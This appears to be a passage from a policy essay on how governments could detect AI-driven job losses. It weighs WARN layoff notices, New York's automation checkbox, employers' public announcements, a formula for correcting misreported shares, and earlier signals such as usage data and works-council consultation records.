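Notices lead other measures of job loss by one to two months, as expected from a 60-day rule. If a state's notices cover 1,000 more workers than usual in one month, the state can expect about 270 more new unemployment claims the next month. Its private employers add about 2,100 fewer jobs over the next two months, but the unemployment rate barely changes.

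The fall in job growth is larger than the number of workers on the notices, probably because many employers that don't have to file them cut jobs at the same time as those that do. This is why the indicator works even though notices cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and about 2% of new unemployment claims. The indicator's correlation with layoffs is 0.81 at workplaces with 50 or more employees and 0.38 at smaller ones.

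Layoff notices also give an earlier signal than the government's survey. In the 2008 recession, notices rose sharply in October, two months before layoffs rose in the survey. The survey is published with a two-month lag, whereas Krolikowski and Lunsford can count a month's notices about two weeks after it ends. With their data, an official could have seen the rise in notices in mid-November 2008, instead of waiting until February 2009 for the survey to show the rise in layoffs.

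Layoff notices improve unemployment forecasts modestly. Krolikowski and Lunsford forecast the unemployment rate for 2008 to 2019 with and without the notices, using only those that employers had filed by the date of each forecast. In a standard model, the notices made no real difference one or two months ahead. They reduced the typical error by about 3% three months ahead and 6% nine months to a year ahead. At one year, the error fell from 1.29 percentage points to 1.21. Many of these gains are only borderline statistically significant, and the period included just one recession.

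Layoff notices give two months' warning, but they help most with forecasts for nine months ahead. This is because a wave of layoffs tends to be followed by more job losses and, later, slower hiring, so unemployment keeps rising.

### Recent readings

In October 2025, employers gave layoff notices to 39,006 workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Notices of Impending Layoffs by US Companies Surged in October* (2025). Monthly counts since 2006 had been higher only in 2008, 2009, 2020 and May 2025. But unemployment did not jump afterward. The rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and has stayed below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

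Monthly counts of layoff notices are noisy. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Jobs Report* (2025) counted 723 notices in October 2025 and 281 in November, a fall of 61%, although late publication by some states may explain part of it. Revelio Labs' *Mass-layoff Notices* (2026) reports that the number of workers given notice rose slightly in April 2026, mostly in wholesale trade. Blake's *List of companies laying off employees in December* (2026) reports that notices filed by late November covered more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs in December 2026. More than half worked for Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream, which gave notice to 2,346 people in California and Maryland.

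This noise could easily hide job losses from AI. If AI caused 200,000 extra layoffs, spread evenly over a year, and notices covered the usual 1.5% of them, notices would cover an extra 250 workers a month, compared with a monthly average of about 22,500 in the late 2010s. Even if AI layoffs happened mainly at large firms and notices covered 10% of them, the increase would be about 1,700 workers a month, fewer than in Dreyer's cut alone.

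Local figures are easier to interpret. The Upjohn Institute's *Michigan layoff notices show continued pressure in EV supply chain, higher education* (2026) identified pressure in those two industries from only seven notices, covering just over 540 workers, in the first quarter of 2026. A state where several call centres filed notices in one quarter could similarly conclude that the industry was under pressure, but it would still have to guess the cause.

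### New York's question about automation

New York was the first state to ask employers whether AI was a cause of their layoffs. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul said she would have the state's labour department ask about AI in its layoff notices, to collect data on how technology affects workers. Clark and Foreman pointed out in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that her proposal did not explain how employers should present the information or how the state would use it.

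Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. By May 2026, more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Employers cited economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or relocation.

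The count was apparently still zero on 3 December 2026, when Giella (2026) wrote in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no New York notice had cited AI. The article may repeat the spring figure, because it gives no new total of filers and refers to "the year since" the change.

### Why nobody ticked the box

AI may have caused very few of these layoffs. If it had contributed to 2% of them and every employer had answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 ticked the box would be only about 4%. So either the true share was below about 2% or some employers did not disclose AI's role. A share that low is possible even though employers nationally blamed AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025, because a few large companies can account for most of such a total.

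Some layoffs have several causes, such as a lost client and new software. The form asks only whether technology "contributed", so the company should tick the box in these cases. However, National Law Review notes that employers may be unsure whether the state means a contributing factor or the sole reason.

The wording also leaves out some job losses that AI causes. If a software company dismisses 300 people to pay for data centres, AI is the reason, but nothing has automated their work. If a bank dismisses staff because it expects AI to save time next year, it could truthfully say that no technology has replaced them yet.

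Employers have little to gain from ticking the box. They would have to name the technology in a document that reporters and unions can read, and workers might ask whether the software can do their jobs. Leaving the box blank appears to have no consequences. The state changed its form but not its WARN law, so employers may not be sure that they have to answer. Without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox," Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella.

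Companies' statements to other audiences suggest that nondisclosure is part of the explanation. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, its message to staff described AI as a reason to run a leaner organisation. A few days later, Jassy told investors that AI had not really driven the cuts, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture. The blank box is consistent with what he told investors but harder to reconcile with the message to staff.

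Goldman Sachs told its staff in October 2025 that it would slow hiring and cut a limited number of jobs as it reorganised around AI. That statement was mostly about future hiring, but the form covers only the layoff in the notice. Neither company's answer was clearly false. A regulator would need to see internal budgets to know whether either should have ticked the box.

Connecticut's new rule on AI in layoff notices, in force since October 2026, will provide another test, as will California's SB 951.

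### Blaming AI for other cuts

Employers are much more willing to mention AI when they announce job cuts to the public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced cuts and the reasons employers give. In the first eleven months of 2026, it counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI, 21% of the total, according to Giella.

Employers can also blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. A company that overhired or lost customers may prefer to say that it is modernising, and in earlier survey evidence many hiring managers admitted emphasising AI because that explanation is better received. Employers can also be sincerely mistaken, as Commonwealth Bank was about its voice bot. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that labour data do not support the number of cuts employers attribute to AI. It cites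 Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-data company, as saying that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes.

The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI changes far more from month to month than the use of AI could. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports 20,992 such cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure, which implies about 1,300 in October.

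One company may account for much of the jump. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, its November figure includes jobs that may last up to four more years.

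The 21% is also a share of announced cuts, which are a small part of all layoffs. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at Glassdoor, compared Challenger's 71,321 cuts for November 2025 with roughly 1.7 million layoffs in federal data (Fortune, 2025). If 1.7 million is a typical month, the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 are less than 1% of all layoffs. That figure is too low if small firms replace people with AI without announcing it.

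### How the errors distort an estimate

In an invented example, 100,000 people lose their jobs in a year, 10,000 of them because of AI. In notices to the state, employers cite AI for 20% of the job losses it caused and 1% of those it didn't. In public announcements, they cite it for 60% of the job losses it caused and 15% of those it didn't. The next year, another 100,000 people lose their jobs, 20,000 of them because of AI.

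| | True share due to AI | Share in notices | Share in announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 2.9% | 19.5% |
| Second year | 20% | 4.8% | 24% |
| Second year, if wrongful blame in announcements falls to 5% | 20% | 4.8% | 16% |

The notices greatly understate job losses from AI but show that they are growing. The announcements come closer to the true share in the second year but mislead about the trend. If employers become less inclined to blame AI, the announced share falls from 19.5% to 16% while the true share doubles.

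A researcher who knew both error rates could correct the reported share. If *r* is the reported share, *s* is the proportion of true cases that employers admit, and *w* is the proportion of other cases that they wrongly blame on AI, the true share is (*r* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*). For the first year's notices, that gives (0.029 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01), or 10%.

The true share behind Challenger's 21% depends heavily on error rates that nobody knows. If employers admit AI's role in 60% of the cases it caused and wrongly blame it in 5% of the others, the true share is 29%. If they wrongly blame it in 20% of the others instead, the true share is 2.5%.

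New York's zero implies only that the share of layoffs to which AI contributed, multiplied by the share of employers who admit it, is probably below 2%. If AI contributed to a tenth of the layoffs, fewer than about one in five of the employers involved were willing to say so.

A state could estimate the error rates by auditing a random sample of notices. The form could also include questions whose answers inspectors can check. The answer to "Did software take over any of these workers' tasks in the past year, and which?" is easier to verify than an employer's account of what caused the layoffs. SB 951 partly does this by including a question about which job functions the technology will take over, but employers answer it only after deciding that AI was a substantial cause.

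### Regular reports from employers

Other bills would require employers to report on AI at fixed intervals, whether or not they plan layoffs. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. According to Giella, the bill would require private firms and federal bodies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, says the data would also cover changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

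The New York legislature has passed a similar bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

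Regular reports have an advantage over notices because they can include jobs an employer never fills. If 30% of the call centre's agents leave each year, it loses about five a month. If it stopped replacing them in April, when the pilot starts, a report for the second quarter could show about 15 unfilled jobs. The labour department could see this in July or August, more than a year before the planned layoff. A yearly report might not arrive until the following spring.

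But the employer would still decide whether AI was the reason, and would face the same temptations as New York's filers. Compulsory reports would probably be more complete than a checkbox if false answers carried a penalty and officials compared the reports with payroll records, but they would be less useful as a warning if they covered only layoffs that had already happened.

Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require notice before AI or other automated technology eliminates jobs, or cuts hours by at least a quarter of total workforce time, within twelve months. It would cover employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. The notice would have to describe the tasks and name the supplier. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up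 to $10,000 a day.

That bill might cover the call centre even if it shrank only by not replacing people who left, because the definition refers to eliminating positions and does not mention dismissals. Its penalties might also make employers more reluctant to attribute job losses to technology, so the stronger protection could leave the state with less honest data.

### Signals that don't depend on the employer's explanation

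Payroll and vacancy data cover far more firms than notices do, and employers have no reason to distort them. They can also be published very quickly, as when Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026) appeared on 3 December. But payroll data show only that the call centre went from 200 agents to 120, not why. A sharp fall in job advertisements for call-centre agents could be due to software, lower customer spending or work moving abroad.

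Researchers can better estimate AI's effect on job advertisements by comparing occupations. If advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 30% and those for hotel receptionists with similar pay fell by 10%, a recession or interest rates that affected both would explain about a third of the drop in call-centre advertisements. AI or offshoring might explain the rest.

Goodger and Wierzbicka report on a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, officials and campaigners ranked such indicators. They put four at the top:

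- vacancies for junior jobs
- exposure to AI, and its actual use, in each occupation
- changes that AI causes in how firms are structured
- the share of GDP that goes to workers

Junior vacancies should fall first, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The workers' share of GDP would probably fall last, and by then many jobs might already have gone. Goodger and Wierzbicka warn against treating exposure to AI as a forecast of job losses. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, but employers may not use it that way.

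Confidential surveys may get more candid answers than public filings because firms don't have to worry about how investors or unions will react. In late October and early November 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland added a question about AI's effect on employment and hiring to its survey of local firms (Isler 2026, *SORCE Insights*). But firms may still not know how AI will affect their staffing, and a regional survey reaches few firms in any one industry.

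AI companies hold the most direct evidence of AI use. The supplier of the call centre's software could see calls moving from agents to the system week by week, starting with the pilot. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the law to require AI providers to give researchers access to such data, so that researchers can check what firms report about their own use. They point out that providers benefit when people assume that AI at work is inevitable, which is a reason not to rely on what they choose to publish.

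Usage data can mislead too. If the system answers 2,000 calls a week, the company may need fewer agents, or customers who used to give up on hold may now be getting through. The provider may also sell to a software vendor and never learn which call centre uses the system. The data would be most useful if a statistical office could match them with each firm's payroll records under strict confidentiality. It could then see whether firms shrink after they start using AI heavily and whether similar firms that don't use it shrink too.

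Records of consultation could reveal plans even earlier. In January, before there was any usage to measure, the call centre's works council would see the budget for 80 fewer jobs. Governments do not collect this information systematically, and the council may have to keep it secret. A labour ministry could ask councils for a short confidential report on the type of system, the occupations affected and the expected change in jobs, and publish only totals by industry.

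Companies would never carry out many of those plans. If councils reported 1,000 plans to cut 80 jobs each and companies carried out half of them, the reported cuts would total 80,000 jobs and the actual cuts 40,000. After a few years, the ministry would know roughly how much to discount the reported totals. The larger gap is that the reports would miss firms without councils, which include most small employers and nearly all American employers.

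### What would arrive before the harm

The table applies each signal to the call centre, which pilots the software in April of the first year and dismisses 80 agents in September of the second.

| Signal | When it would appear | Would it identify AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation records | January to March, first year | Yes, from the business case |
| Usage data | From April, first year | It would show use, but not the effect on jobs |
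| Job advertisements | Soon after hiring stops | No |
| Quarterly report on unfilled jobs | A month or two after the quarter in which hiring stops | Only if the employer says so |
| WARN notice | July, second year | Only in a few states, and only if the employer says so |
| Quarterly report on layoffs | October or later, second year | Only if the employer says so |
| Unemployment claims | After the layoff | No |

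For the 80 agents, a WARN notice arrives before the job losses but too late for a government to set up a retraining course. A course that takes six months to organise and six to complete would have to begin in the September when the software reaches all the agents. Only consultation records, usage data and signs of a hiring stop could come early enough. A large company may announce its plans years ahead, as Procter & Gamble did, but smaller employers seldom have investors who expect such announcements.

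For the 120 agents who stay, the harm starts with the first scored call. Of the entries in the table, only consultation records would exist before then, and they would help those agents only if someone acted on them before the pilot.
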